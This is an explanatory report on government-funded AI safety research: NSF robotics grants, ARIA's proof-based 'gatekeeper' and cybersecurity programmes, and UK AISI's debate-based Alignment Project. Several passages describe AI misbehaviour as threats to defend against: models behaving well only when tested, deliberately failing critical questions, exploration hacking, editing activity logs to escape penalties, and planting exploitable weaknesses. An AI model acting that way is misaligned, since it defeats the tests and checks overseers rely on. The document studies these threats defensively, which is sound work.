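2. During deployment, the robot monitors itself for situations outside its training, adapts to them and records what happened. The researchers use these records to improve the next version.

They also want a theory of which data are most useful for safety. A four-legged robot learns little from another hour on flat ground, but a lot from slipping on oil. They plan to test this in a search-and-rescue exercise with unpredictable terrain and weather. Matni told Mallon, "I'm okay with losing a few robots". That is reasonable for a laboratory robot, but the method is hard to justify for a system whose first serious failure could be a disaster.

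Utah's project, a $439,425 grant to Daniel Brown, is openly about what Brown (2025), in *High-Confidence Guarantees for Safe Reward and Policy Learning Under Uncertainty*, calls "The Alignment Problem". Engineers often train a robot by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error to earn a high score, or "reward". Because people find it hard to write down a reward that captures what they want, the robot can instead infer one from their demonstrations or other feedback. It may infer the wrong one, so Brown wants a limit on how much harm the mistake could do. A typical guarantee of this kind has the form:

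P(best possible score − robot's score ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Both scores use the reward the person really has in mind, ε is the largest acceptable shortfall, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot has watched someone lay a table ten times. It draws 1,000 possible rewards, favouring those that best explain the demonstrations, and calculates how well its plan would do under each. If the plan falls less than 5% short of the best possible score under 960 of them, the robot can be 96% confident that the plan is good enough. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration. Brown also plans "unit tests", short checks of whether a system's learned goals match a person's.

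The confidence figure is only as reliable as the robot's assumptions about people. If the person lays the table carelessly and the robot treats every movement as deliberate, it may be confidently wrong. Brown recognises this problem in a slide that reads "Human input is messy!"

Oregon State's project approaches the same problem differently, by writing social and ethical norms in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In *No Bad Surprises*, Saisubramanian, Abbas and colleagues (2025) hope to guarantee that a robot follows every norm its designers give it while it carries out a separate task. But the worst surprises come when a robot breaks a norm nobody thought to write down, such as not swerving dangerously to avoid a traffic cone. So the team also plans to generate norms that would surprise the engineers, and to have robots ask people questions when the answers would be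 most informative.

### The 2025 workshop: robots and chatbots

NSF's grantees met at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February 2025. Because so many of them worked on control or formal methods, the organisers also invited researchers who study language models and the theory of machine learning. In their report, Alur and colleagues say that the need for safe robots and autonomous vehicles prompted NSF's programme. They consider safety just as important for chatbots and AI that recommends medical treatments, but "less well-defined".

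The participants discussed three meanings of safety. A robotics researcher can often define it by the state of the machine, for example by requiring that a drone not hit the ceiling. Others define it as resistance to attack. It can also depend on the people who use the system, who may reasonably distrust a model that gives a correct answer for the wrong reasons. The participants agreed that context matters for robots too, since a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could injure a frail person at home.

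The participants acknowledged that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, and that strong formal bounds on large language models are hard to achieve in practice. Probabilistic guarantees are more feasible, but they can miss rare events and rely on assumptions about future inputs that may prove false. The participants also worried that a system designed around exaggerated worst cases could become so cautious that it was less safe.

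Alur and colleagues proposed that designers treat safety as a main goal from the start, alongside accuracy. They wanted a research programme that would bring together four groups:

- researchers in human–AI interaction, to find out which guarantees people need before they can trust a system
- machine learning theorists, to design algorithms with safety guarantees
- developers of foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks), to build in safety and defend against attacks
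- formal methods researchers, to check that systems meet their requirements

The problems they listed included how to write safety requirements that depend on context but that a computer can still check, how to measure the uncertainty in a model's predictions, and whether interpretability helps to defend language models. This agenda is wider than NSF's call, because one of the four working groups was entirely about attacks and defences, which NSF had ruled out of scope. It is still an agenda for computer scientists and engineers, with only the first group likely to include many social scientists. The report says that moral concerns "should be central to a safety analysis", but assigns them to none of the four groups.

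Alur and colleagues also argued that government should pay for this work because companies struggle to make money from safety and so give it lower priority. Most of the people at the meeting would benefit from such funding, so their support is weak evidence for the argument, though it may still be right.

NSF has since archived the call, and its programme page names no successor. Existing projects continue, and CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* lists Georgia Tech's part of the Cornell-led project as running until September 2027. NSF has also funded alignment research outside the programme. For example, NSF's *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* is a $599,969 grant for research on how AI systems can reflect their users' intentions. AI Forge is NSF's nearest equivalent since then, but its sponsors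 set the challenges, whereas applicants to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems could choose their own system and define its safety.

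## ARIA's bet on new mathematics and formal verification

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. NSF let every applicant choose a system and define safety for it, but ARIA's programme began with its founding director's theory of how to make powerful AI safe. The director, David Dalrymple, thought that powerful AI should act in critical settings such as power grids only with a checkable proof that it is unlikely to do harm. He also thought the mathematics for stating such proofs did not exist yet, so he set out to fund its development.

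### The case for demanding a proof

AI companies mostly judge safety by testing. They put a fixed set of questions to a model and count the unsafe answers, or they ask skilled people to provoke the worst behaviour they can. In ARIA's original thesis for the programme, Dalrymple argued that such tests can reveal a danger but give little confidence that there is none. Users will ask questions the testers never thought of and build the model into software that calls it repeatedly in untested ways. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that testers spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts.

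Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants expect developers to show that the risk is below a stated level. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for AI and cite the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. The failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they credit to better engineering theory. Better materials presumably helped too, so the comparison may overstate theory's role a little.

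The best argument for the programme is that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A few hundred lines of code can check a proof that took an enormous search to find. An AI system that nobody trusts can therefore do the searching, and people only have to trust the small checker. As AI systems become more capable, finding proofs should get easier, while testing gets harder because there is more to test and the system may be better at hiding its faults.

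The method also doesn't require understanding the AI system. The rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well, and a model of an AI system's surroundings may likewise be simpler than the system. Rivals who don't trust each other can also run the same checker on the same proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that some nuclear treaties became possible largely because each side could verify what the other was doing. These advantages depend on researchers being able to prove something useful about real AI systems, which is disputed.

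### The gatekeeper, step by step

Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal "guaranteed safe AI". It needs a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. It also needs a verifier, which shows how far the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. Ideally the verifier produces a proof certificate, a record of the proof detailed enough for a simple program to check.

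ARIA's original design turned this into a workflow that Dalrymple called a "gatekeeper":

1. Specially trained copies of a frontier model help scientists and engineers write the world model. People review every change, much as programmers review each other's code.
2. The people affected discuss which risks they will accept, and another copy helps turn their decision into a specification.
3. Developers train a further copy into a specialised controller, using methods that make it easy to verify.
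4. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and writes out a certificate.
5. A small program, itself formally verified, checks the certificate. The controller goes into service only if the certificate passes.
6. Monitors then compare incoming data with the world model, in case the real world departs from it.

People have to audit the work of the models in the first two steps, and Dalrymple wanted to limit those models to roughly human ability. The systems that train the controller and search for proofs could be far more capable. The public would never use any of these models directly. In its 2025 call for a machine learning team, ARIA described a secure facility that would keep frontier AI contained and release only narrow products with guarantees.

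The original thesis includes an example of a specification. In simplified form, it is:

P(someone comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not if it did nothing) < 0.0001

Because the comparison is with doing nothing, a grid controller isn't blamed for an outage that a storm would have caused anyway. But a controller that never did anything would pass, so the design also calls for a specification of success at the task.

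Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part of the proposal by strength. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no numerical guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for a person to read). Ordinary testing scores 1 or 2, and they want at least 8 for a strong guarantee. In a revision of ARIA's thesis, Dalrymple also accepted level 7, which allows an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a process would get the right answer if it had enough time, data and computing power. This is a concession, because such a proof doesn't show how far off the answer is when those resources are limited.

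### A worked example: one day on a power grid

Suppose an AI controller keeps spare generators running so that a grid can survive breakdowns. The figures here are invented, and the model is far simpler than any real one. There can be between zero and six spare generators, and zero means a blackout. In any ten minutes:

- there is a 2% chance that a breakdown or a jump in demand uses up a spare
- there is a 20% chance that the controller adds a spare, unless it already has six
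- otherwise nothing changes.

Under the specification, a day that starts with at least five spares must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a blackout.

The AI system searching for a proof looks for a "danger score" for every state of the grid. A blackout must score 1, no state may score below zero, and the score should not tend to rise. Suppose it proposes 0.1 for one spare generator, 0.01 for two, 0.001 for three and so on, down to 0.000001 for six. The checker then works out the average score ten minutes later. With three spares, this is:

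0.02 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.0001 + 0.78 × 0.001 = 0.001

The average has not risen, and the same is true for any number of spares from one to five. With six, the controller can't add another, and the average rises by 0.00000018. A day has 144 ten-minute steps, so if the grid starts with five spares, its average score at the end of the day is at most:

0.00001 + 144 × 0.00000018 ≈ 0.000036

If a blackout lasts until the end of the day, every day with a blackout ends with a score of 1. The chance of a blackout therefore can't be higher than the average score. It is at most 0.000036, or about 1 in 28,000, so the controller passes. The checker needed a few short sums to establish this, without simulating any days. If the grid started with four spares, the same certificate would give a limit of 0.000126, and the checker would reject it.

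The proof is only about the model, though, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for the model being wrong. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, the chance that it stays right for n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with a one-in-a-million chance of error every ten minutes, the chance of an error during the day could be 0.000144, which is four times the risk in the proof. The two risks add up to about 0.00018, so the controller is no longer guaranteed to meet its target.

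Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. That is fair, but it means the approach depends as much on the engineers who audit the model as on the mathematicians who write the proof.

### Why the programme funds category theory

Engineers need several kinds of model to describe a real grid. Voltage changes continuously, so they describe it with differential equations, but a switch is either on or off and needs a discrete model. They can estimate how often a generator fails, but nobody knows the odds that an attacker will strike a particular substation, so a proof has to cover every attack on a list. Researchers have good mathematical languages for each of these, but no general way to join a model in one language to a model in another and still prove things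 about the result. Dalrymple's thesis gives the example of an epidemic in which a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. A researcher should be able to connect a model of the epidemic to a model of the grid.

Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how things fit together. A category consists of objects and arrows between them, and if one arrow ends where another begins, they join to make a single arrow. For example, an arrow for a power station that turns fuel into electricity can join an arrow for a city that turns electricity into heat and light. The theory describes how arrows join, so it applies whether the power station is modelled as a set of equations or a table of probabilities. ARIA hopes that researchers can use it to prove that a whole system is safe if each part meets its own specification and the parts fit together properly.

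In the programme's second thesis, published in May 2026, ARIA compares its most ambitious aim to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the theory behind most modern databases. Codd's theory was useful because programmers built practical software on it. ARIA also planned for practical software, and Innovate UK Business Connect advertised £14.2m for three to six teams to turn the new mathematics into tools that engineers could use. A language general enough to describe both epidemics and power stations may still be too abstract for the people who manage them.

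### The 22 theory projects

ARIA lists 22 projects in the theory part of the programme. The table sorts them by title, so the groups are only approximate, and several of the category theory projects are also about probability.

| Main field | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Category theory | 10 | Rules for joining systems together; diagrams that stand for random processes |
| Programming languages, including probabilistic programming and type theory | 5 | Types that track the behaviour of programs with random steps |
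| Verification and control | 5 | Certificates for AI agents; logic for verifying machine learning |
| Learning theory | 1 | Vanessa Kosoy's project on the theory of safe learning |
| Complex systems | 1 | World models at several levels of detail |

Mirco Giacobbe's project at the University of Birmingham is the closest to the grid example. He works on "supermartingale certificates". A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average, like the danger score when the grid has between one and five spares. The simplest certificates prove that a system will avoid a bad state or reach a good one. Giacobbe wants certificates for temporal logic, which can express longer patterns, such as "whenever a line fails, power eventually returns, and no other line overloads in the meantime". A real grid has too many states to list with their scores, so an AI system might have to learn the score as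 a neural network. ARIA's second thesis treats such "neural certificates" as promising for systems too complicated for a handwritten proof.

Nobuko Yoshida's project at Oxford concerns systems with many independent parts. In programming, a type is a label that stops a program from, say, adding a number to a name. A session type describes the sequence of messages that programs exchange. It might require a program that receives a request to disconnect a power line to reply yes or no before doing anything else. According to the University of Oxford, Yoshida's team adds probabilities to session types because the behaviour of autonomous components is uncertain. An engineer could then allow for a component that sometimes fails to reply. Oxford also received £682,000 for Sam Staton's work on probability and category theory.

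The project leaders are an unusual group for an AI safety programme. Most work at British universities, and others are in Pisa and Tallinn. Two are independent researchers, one of whom works on the philosophy of category theory. ARIA funded social scientists through a separate strand. None of the 22 titles suggests experiments on frontier models.

ARIA's *Funded projects* page listed at least seven of the theory projects as closed by September 2026. They may simply have finished, since the theorists were due to hand their language over to the software teams that month.

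### The machine learning team that ARIA decided not to fund

Dalrymple designed the programme to answer sceptics who said that nobody could specify safety in the real world, that AI with guarantees would be too weak to compete, and that nobody would use it anyway. The theorists and software developers were to answer the first objection, a machine learning team the second, and applications teams the third. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine applications teams had started work by April 2025.

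ARIA set aside £18m, nearly a third of the programme's budget, for the machine learning team. In June 2025 it invited bids for a single award, to run from early 2026 until the end of 2027. It had already paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals. It would not fund universities or for-profit companies directly, because it doubted that they could provide strong enough governance and security. ARIA was concerned with security because the team's techniques could also help people misuse AI. The winner had to be a British non-profit with at least £3.6m from other sources. Applicants could write up to ten pages about their research and 40 about their organisation.

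The deadline was 1 October, and ARIA never chose a winner. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. He told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, then the programme's technical specialist, that he would probably reject every bid. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive.

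The £18m went to the mathematical tools instead. Dalrymple had designed them for physical systems such as grids, and now wanted them to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents too. He hoped that AI companies would also use the tools in training. A model that learns to write code by passing tests may learn to cheat on the tests, but a proof checker accepts only code that is correct in every case. (A model could still exploit a badly written specification.)

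The decision rests on the principle that public money shouldn't buy what companies will build anyway. AI companies seem likely to develop tools for writing code and searching for proofs without public funding. The argument is weaker for the third step of the gatekeeper, training controllers that are easy to verify, because companies have less reason to work on it. The programme also no longer has a team whose main job is to show that a controller with guarantees can outperform one without.

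ARIA (2026) says that directors must cut projects that aren't working because their time is limited. In this case, Dalrymple cut a project before it began, based on a forecast, and the applicants bore much of the burden.

### The second thesis: resilience and cybersecurity

The original plan also depended on international agreement. Dalrymple described a game in which countries and companies decide whether to agree to use superhuman AI only inside gatekeepers until the world is better protected. If they expect this to take 30 years and to earn 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI, none will want the deal. If they expect 13 years and 6%, each does best by keeping the deal as long as the others do. He hoped a successful programme would shift expectations from the first case to the second. The numbers come from his simplified model, and nobody has measured these expectations.

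When Ammann rewrote the thesis in May 2026, she judged that a timely agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had also given up its hypothesis that the most dangerous frontier models might stay out of general circulation, saying that the progress of frontier models had disproved it. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if anyone can get a similar model without one.

Ammann's alternative is to make society harder to attack. She observes that AI agents now write software far faster than people can check it, and she plans to have fleets of agents write proofs along with the code. The tools would include a shared database that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof, so that thousands of agents could build on each other's work without having to trust each other. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, where mistakes could still go undetected.

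The first application is cybersecurity. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA argued that attackers have the advantage today because they need to find only one way in, while defenders must guard every one. If defenders can prove that a program never departs from its specification, there is no hidden flaw to find. DARPA's HACMS programme had shown that this could work, but such proofs took a lot of labour. The CompCert compiler took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. AI should greatly reduce that labour. ARIA cited a 2025 benchmark by Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues in which ready-made language models produced verified programs for 82% of tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27% in the proof language Lean. Models have improved a great deal since then.

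Each team works in eight-week sprints. It spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software, an independent red team attacks the software for a week, and the team uses the last week to review the results and choose a harder target. The attackers can watch the whole development process, which makes this a tougher test than most software gets. ARIA says the proofs don't cover threats such as stolen passwords, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. It estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would prevent less than half of that cost.

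ARIA offered £20m and committed £22m to eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA asks whether the projects' methods could support an effort on the scale of the one to fix the Y2K date bug.

### Is it still alignment research?

ARIA is still building a mathematical assurance toolkit for AI, which it describes as its unchanged core mission, but the toolkit's purpose has changed. In 2024 it was meant to help control powerful AI systems. Most of the new applications would protect software against any attacker, human or AI, but a protection such as a verified firewall does not make a model act as its developers intend.

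The second thesis even leaves alignment to others. Ammann writes that the programme's success depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI agents are, and she plans to monitor whether it is safe to assume that frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. She describes her field as "AI assurance and civilisational resilience" in *Nora Ammann*, her profile on the site of MATS, a research training programme. During 2026 ARIA also moved Safeguarded AI from a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI" to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

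The original programme did not aim to give AI systems good intentions either. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that their approach does not depend on how developers produce an AI system, as long as someone can verify what it does. It therefore fits the half of AISI's definition that concerns stopping a system from taking dangerous actions even if it tries to. Some of the current work still fits there, including the project on containing AI agents and the tools for scalable oversight, which help people supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check directly. The rest is better described as computer security that uses AI, so the whole £59m probably should not be counted as public spending on alignment.

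### Scaling Trust

ARIA runs a second programme, Scaling Trust, in the same research area with nearly £50m in funding. It is based on ARIA's expectation that AI agents will soon negotiate and trade on people's behalf, often with agents they have no reason to trust. The programme's *Funded projects* page lists seven teams building open-source tools and two working on theory. A competition called the Arena will test the tools against hostile agents.

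The programme recruits from cryptography, computer security, robotics and manufacturing, and from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Amanda Prorok's team at Cambridge, for example, hides watermarks in the movements of robots so that others can confirm which control program a robot is running. The theorists are studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI itself. They are also studying "self-proving" models, which learn to give a checkable proof with each answer. Such a proof would verify a single answer, much as the gatekeeper was meant to verify a controller. The tools and theory strands remain open to applicants, with awards every quarter.

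## The UK Alignment Project and the division of alignment into problems for other fields

David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI around the idea of a proof for every AI system in a critical job. The alignment team at UK AISI thinks full formal proofs may be too hard to achieve, and experiments on today's models may be too weak to show that a much more capable model is safe. It also believes no known technical safeguard will be reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work.

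In the spring of 2025 the team published a plan to address this. They would take a promising proposal for aligning AI, find the steps that nobody can yet justify, and restate each one as a problem that a specialist in another field could solve without first becoming an alignment researcher. AISI would then pay specialists to work on many of these problems at once. The Alignment Project, which opened that July, provided the money.

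### A safety case with holes in it

AISI's team writes sketches of safety cases for AI systems that don't exist yet, and leaves the holes showing. The method works roughly like this:

1. Choose a claim about an AI system, such as that it answers questions honestly.
2. Split the claim into smaller ones that would together establish it.
3. Note which of these nobody can support with theory or data.
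4. State each gap as a problem in an established field, along with the assumptions a solver may make.
5. Find researchers with the right expertise, including people who have never worked on alignment, and fund them.

The team argues that working this way helps researchers coordinate. Researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, so nobody may work on a problem that is neither, even if everything else depends on it. A sketch makes such a problem visible and lets each specialist see what to take for granted. For example, someone designing ways to supervise a model can assume that someone else will find the rare inputs that make it misbehave.

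According to the team, most of its research problems don't depend on progress on the others, and there are enough of them for ten times as many alignment theorists. Dividing the work this way helps only if the results can be combined. If the proposal behind a set of problems is mistaken, specialists may spend years on problems that matter only to that proposal. One reader who commented on the plan did not expect the team's main proposal, training by debate, to succeed, but thought work on many of the problems would be useful anyway. The team agreed that some of the results should not depend on debate.

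The first sketches concern honesty. A dishonest system could hide the facts people need to judge whether it is safe. People could ask an honest system whether a plan would do harm, and could use it for further alignment research without fearing sabotage. Honesty is also easier to define than most of what people want from AI. But it isn't enough, since an honest AI doing research can still be wrong.

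The team hopes to support these claims with asymptotic guarantees, which Dalrymple accepted only as a concession. Such a proof assumes ample resources, including good human data, so the team would also need separate evidence that real training gets close to what the proof describes.

### Irving's case for outsiders

In a keynote talk on 28 October 2025, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment research, most of them on a handful of approaches. He argued that a new approach is therefore more likely to transform the subject than it would be in a mature field. Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote up the talk as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*.

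His precedents come from theoretical computer science. One is public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate in secret and rests on a few ideas, chiefly that some calculations are easy to do and very hard to reverse. Another is the PCP theorem, which shows that anyone can rewrite a mathematical proof so that a checker who reads a few randomly chosen places will probably notice if it is wrong. Few people would have guessed beforehand that either was possible.

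These are famous successes, and Irving could hardly have listed the ideas that went nowhere. The cryptographers also knew exactly what a solution had to do. Lau and colleagues admit that alignment's core concepts are fuzzy and its definitions unfinished, so they want AISI to state problems in each discipline's terms and say what each version leaves out. The case for outsiders depends heavily on how well AISI's staff do this. The small number of person-years is also a reason for more research of every kind, including more of what the field already does, so only the concentration on a few approaches is a reason to bring in newcomers in particular.

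Irving also said that nobody knows what kind of problem alignment is, and he described two extreme possibilities. In "Adversaria", a capable model finds and exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so a safety method has to withstand the worst the model could do. In "Basinland", training can settle into many patterns of behaviour, and developers who get close to a good one can reach it with ordinary engineering and some help from AI. Cryptographers and complexity theorists are used to assuming a hostile opponent, so they would probably be most valuable in Adversaria. Basinland would suit people who train and test models. Irving prefers research that would be useful in both worlds or would help to show which is real.

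He accepts that every project AISI funds may fail, but argues that good evidence that alignment is very hard would still be useful, because governments and companies could take it into account when deciding how fast to deploy AI.

OpenAI used a similar argument to explain its £5.6m contribution. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" outside the company's laboratories, on the grounds that nobody yet knows which approaches will last. Research is uncorrelated in this sense if it wouldn't fail for the same reason as everyone else's. Ten teams that share a false assumption will fail together, so an eleventh team with a different assumption may be worth more than its individual chance of success suggests.

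### Training by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, a person judges the debate, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one system says a patient can go home and the other says she needs surgery. A nurse judging the debate could not decide this alone, but the debaters might narrow their disagreement to one measurement on a scan, which the nurse can check. If a lie always leads to a step the judge can see is false, then honesty is the winning strategy and training should produce honest systems.

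In UK AISI's sketch, a developer has to defend four claims before anyone should trust a system trained this way. The table lists each claim with a problem that could undermine it and the researchers who might help. The last column is approximate because several fields could work on most of the problems.

| Claim | What could go wrong | Who might help |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to play the game well | A model avoids trying certain moves, so training never rewards or corrects them | Learning theorists, interpretability researchers |
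| The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well | The dishonest side has a winning strategy, or the judge is biased | Complexity theorists, game theorists, cognitive scientists |
| The systems behave in much the same way once in service | An unusual input sets off bad behaviour | Interpretability researchers, learning theorists |
| Correct answers most of the time are good enough | The few wrong answers are the ones that matter | Learning theorists, complexity theorists |

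#### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with human debaters, part of research that Beth Barnes wrote up in 2020, exposed a serious fault in the second claim. A dishonest debater can build a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't say which step fails, and the dishonest one may not know either. The judge checks a step or two, finds nothing wrong and believes the argument. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

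A simple example from arithmetic is a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime without finding either factor. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it is prime because no number between 1 and its square root divides it. The debater splits this range into ten parts and claims that each part contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false, and the honest debater has to choose one to dispute. The dishonest debater then splits the disputed part into ten again, and they continue until the judge can check what remains by hand.

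That takes about 300 rounds, and a guess in each round has a one in ten chance of being right. To win reliably, the honest debater would have to find the factor first, and much of today's encryption relies on finding factors being extremely slow. In this case the honest debater could avoid this problem by showing the judge the quick test, but many questions have no such test.

To a complexity theorist, the problem is how fast the work grows as the argument gets longer. A dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument in polynomial time, while an honest debater may need exponential time to refute it. Suppose an argument of n steps takes n² operations to write and 2ⁿ to refute. With 50 steps, writing it takes 2,500 operations and refuting it takes about a million billion. With 60 steps, writing it takes 3,600 operations, and refuting it takes about a thousand times as many as it did with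 50 steps.

Closing a gap like this requires changing the rules of the debate and proving that an honest debater can win under the new ones with a feasible amount of computation. A faster computer or a better-trained debater can't close it. Complexity theorists have studied similar contests since the 1980s, when Shafi Goldwasser, now an adviser to the Alignment Project, helped to define interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

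AISI's own candidate is prover–estimator debate, in which one system, the prover, breaks a question into smaller claims and another, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. The estimator therefore no longer has to point to the mistake. If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all be right, the estimator can assign each step a 99% probability and the conclusion only a 37% probability, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

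If the estimator had given each step 99.9%, however, the conclusion would have had a 90% chance, so a difference of less than one percentage point per step reverses the verdict. The team therefore expects its proofs to need a stability assumption, which rules out arguments where tiny errors change the answer. It has asked theorists to weaken this assumption. It has also asked experimenters to find out how often real arguments violate it and whether obfuscated arguments occur at all when AI systems debate each other.

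#### The judge

The new rules would not help if the judge's answers were wrong. People may be mistaken about a whole topic or reliably fall for certain tricks, which the team compares to chatbot jailbreaks. Random mistakes are less of a problem because a developer can ask several judges and take the majority view. But if most people trust a confident speaker more than a hesitant one, adding judges will not correct the mistake, and training will produce confident debaters.

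Theorists can deal with part of this by assuming that people are wrong about some small, unknown share of questions, rather than that judges' errors are random. They can then look for a form of debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that share could change the result. The reader who doubted debate also asked which human errors would not count as systematic in a sufficiently detailed model. The team replied that its approach still requires a big assumption about people, but a weaker one than assuming unbiased judges.

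Cognitive scientists can run experiments on people to investigate how large the share is and which questions it covers, neither of which mathematics can show. They could also test which ways of presenting a disputed claim lead to fewer errors. Lau and colleagues point out that researchers still spot-check data and outputs by hand, so human biases remain part of the process even if companies automate human feedback in the hope of avoiding the issue.

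#### Experiments on models that exist now

Researchers want to know whether debate will work on future systems that know more than any judge, but they can only experiment on current ones. One method the team suggests is "sandwiching", in which a non-expert works with a model and researchers check whether the pair does as well as an expert. For example, a nurse with a chatbot might try to match a specialist's diagnoses. The expert provides the right answers, which nobody will have for a superhuman system. The team warns that tasks like these may be unusually easy to supervise and so may hide the failures that matter most.

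Another method is a contest in which a red team trains a model to have a bad goal, using any training method within a limit on computing power. A second team then applies the alignment method without knowing what the red team did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour remains. This is a tougher test, though it still depends on the red team's imagination.

### One wrong answer in a thousand

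Suppose researchers solve all these problems and prove that a system answers correctly with probability 1 − ε. If the error rate ε is 0.001, a million answers will include about 1,000 wrong ones. Learning theorists normally treat such errors as if they fell at random across the questions.

Now suppose that 100 of the million questions are critical, such as whether a new control program is safe to install on a power grid. If the errors fall at random, the expected number of critical errors is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is just under 10%. A model that can choose which questions to get wrong could fail all 100 with only a tenth of its allowed errors. It would still be right 99.9% of the time, so measuring average accuracy could not distinguish it from a model that errs at random. The two models differ in much the same way as Basinland and Adversaria.

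One remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. If each answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance that at least two of three answers are wrong is about three in a million. For important decisions, the team similarly suggests averaging over many outputs rather than acting on one. But repetition may not help if a model is deliberately failing on a question, because it can fail every time.

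The team has also asked theorists to define what it calls "unexploitable search". Most programming tasks have a vast number of acceptable solutions, and a model could pick one that leaves a weakness for it to use later. A search method that chose among the solutions with the right kind of randomness would remove that opportunity, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "the right kind" yet.

Two of the project's advisers consider this sort of threat a reason to fund theory. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, says on the UK AISI site that provable guarantees suit cases where a solution must withstand optimisation pressure, and Goldwasser makes a similar point about deliberate attacks. Both are theorists, so their preference isn't surprising, but the arithmetic above supports them by showing that a test on randomly chosen questions is poor evidence about a system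 that can choose when to fail.

### The eleven research areas

The 2025 call listed eleven research areas. According to Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*, they ran in this order, from most theoretical to most empirical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data
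6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
7. Cognitive science
8. Interpretability
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Methods for post-training and elicitation, which shape a model after its initial training or bring out what it can do
11. Empirical investigations into AI monitoring and red teaming

Most of the first seven areas lie largely outside empirical machine learning, and the last four lie mainly within it. The list is much broader than NSF's call for safe learning-enabled systems, but it isn't evidence of how the alignment problem naturally divides. UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen areas the AI safety community "currently underrates". It also said that some areas had more detailed questions largely because its staff and collaborators had worked on them, and that the detail didn't indicate importance. The list omits law, sociology and political science, though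 AISI had funded some research on institutions through its Systemic AI Safety Grants.

AISI divided the areas into questions and encouraged applicants to go straight to the ones for their own discipline. One question for economists came from mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to behave as the designer wants. In one kind of auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever they believe about the others. The rule is robust because the seller doesn't need to know those beliefs.

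UK AISI asked whether economists could make safety mechanisms robust to actions the designer doesn't know about. Suppose a company penalises an AI agent for every forbidden action in its activity log. The rule works if the agent can only obey or disobey, but fails if it can also edit the log. A more capable agent will probably have more such options, and its developers may not think of them all.

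In its agenda, the team asks learning theorists whether a model has found the best strategy when training stops improving it. Existing theory can show that the model has come close if the problem is convex, which means roughly that the landscape of possible errors has a single valley, so walking downhill always leads to the bottom. Neural networks have far more complicated landscapes. A model might also stop improving because it deliberately avoided trying some strategies, which researchers call exploration hacking. The team hopes that singular learning theory will help. This branch of statistics deals better with models like neural networks, in which many different settings can produce the same behaviour.

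One of the agenda's questions for cognitive scientists is how to organise human judgement when a debate depends on a disputed claim. For instance, a developer could show the judge only the claim or the whole argument, and could ask for a verdict or a probability. A psychologist could begin work on this practical question without knowing how to train a model.

### The first 60 grants

In the first round, only about one in eight of the 800-odd applications were shortlisted, and roughly six in ten of the 101 on the shortlist won a grant. The average grant was about £450,000 if the awards used the whole £27m. Some grantees can also get computing credits.

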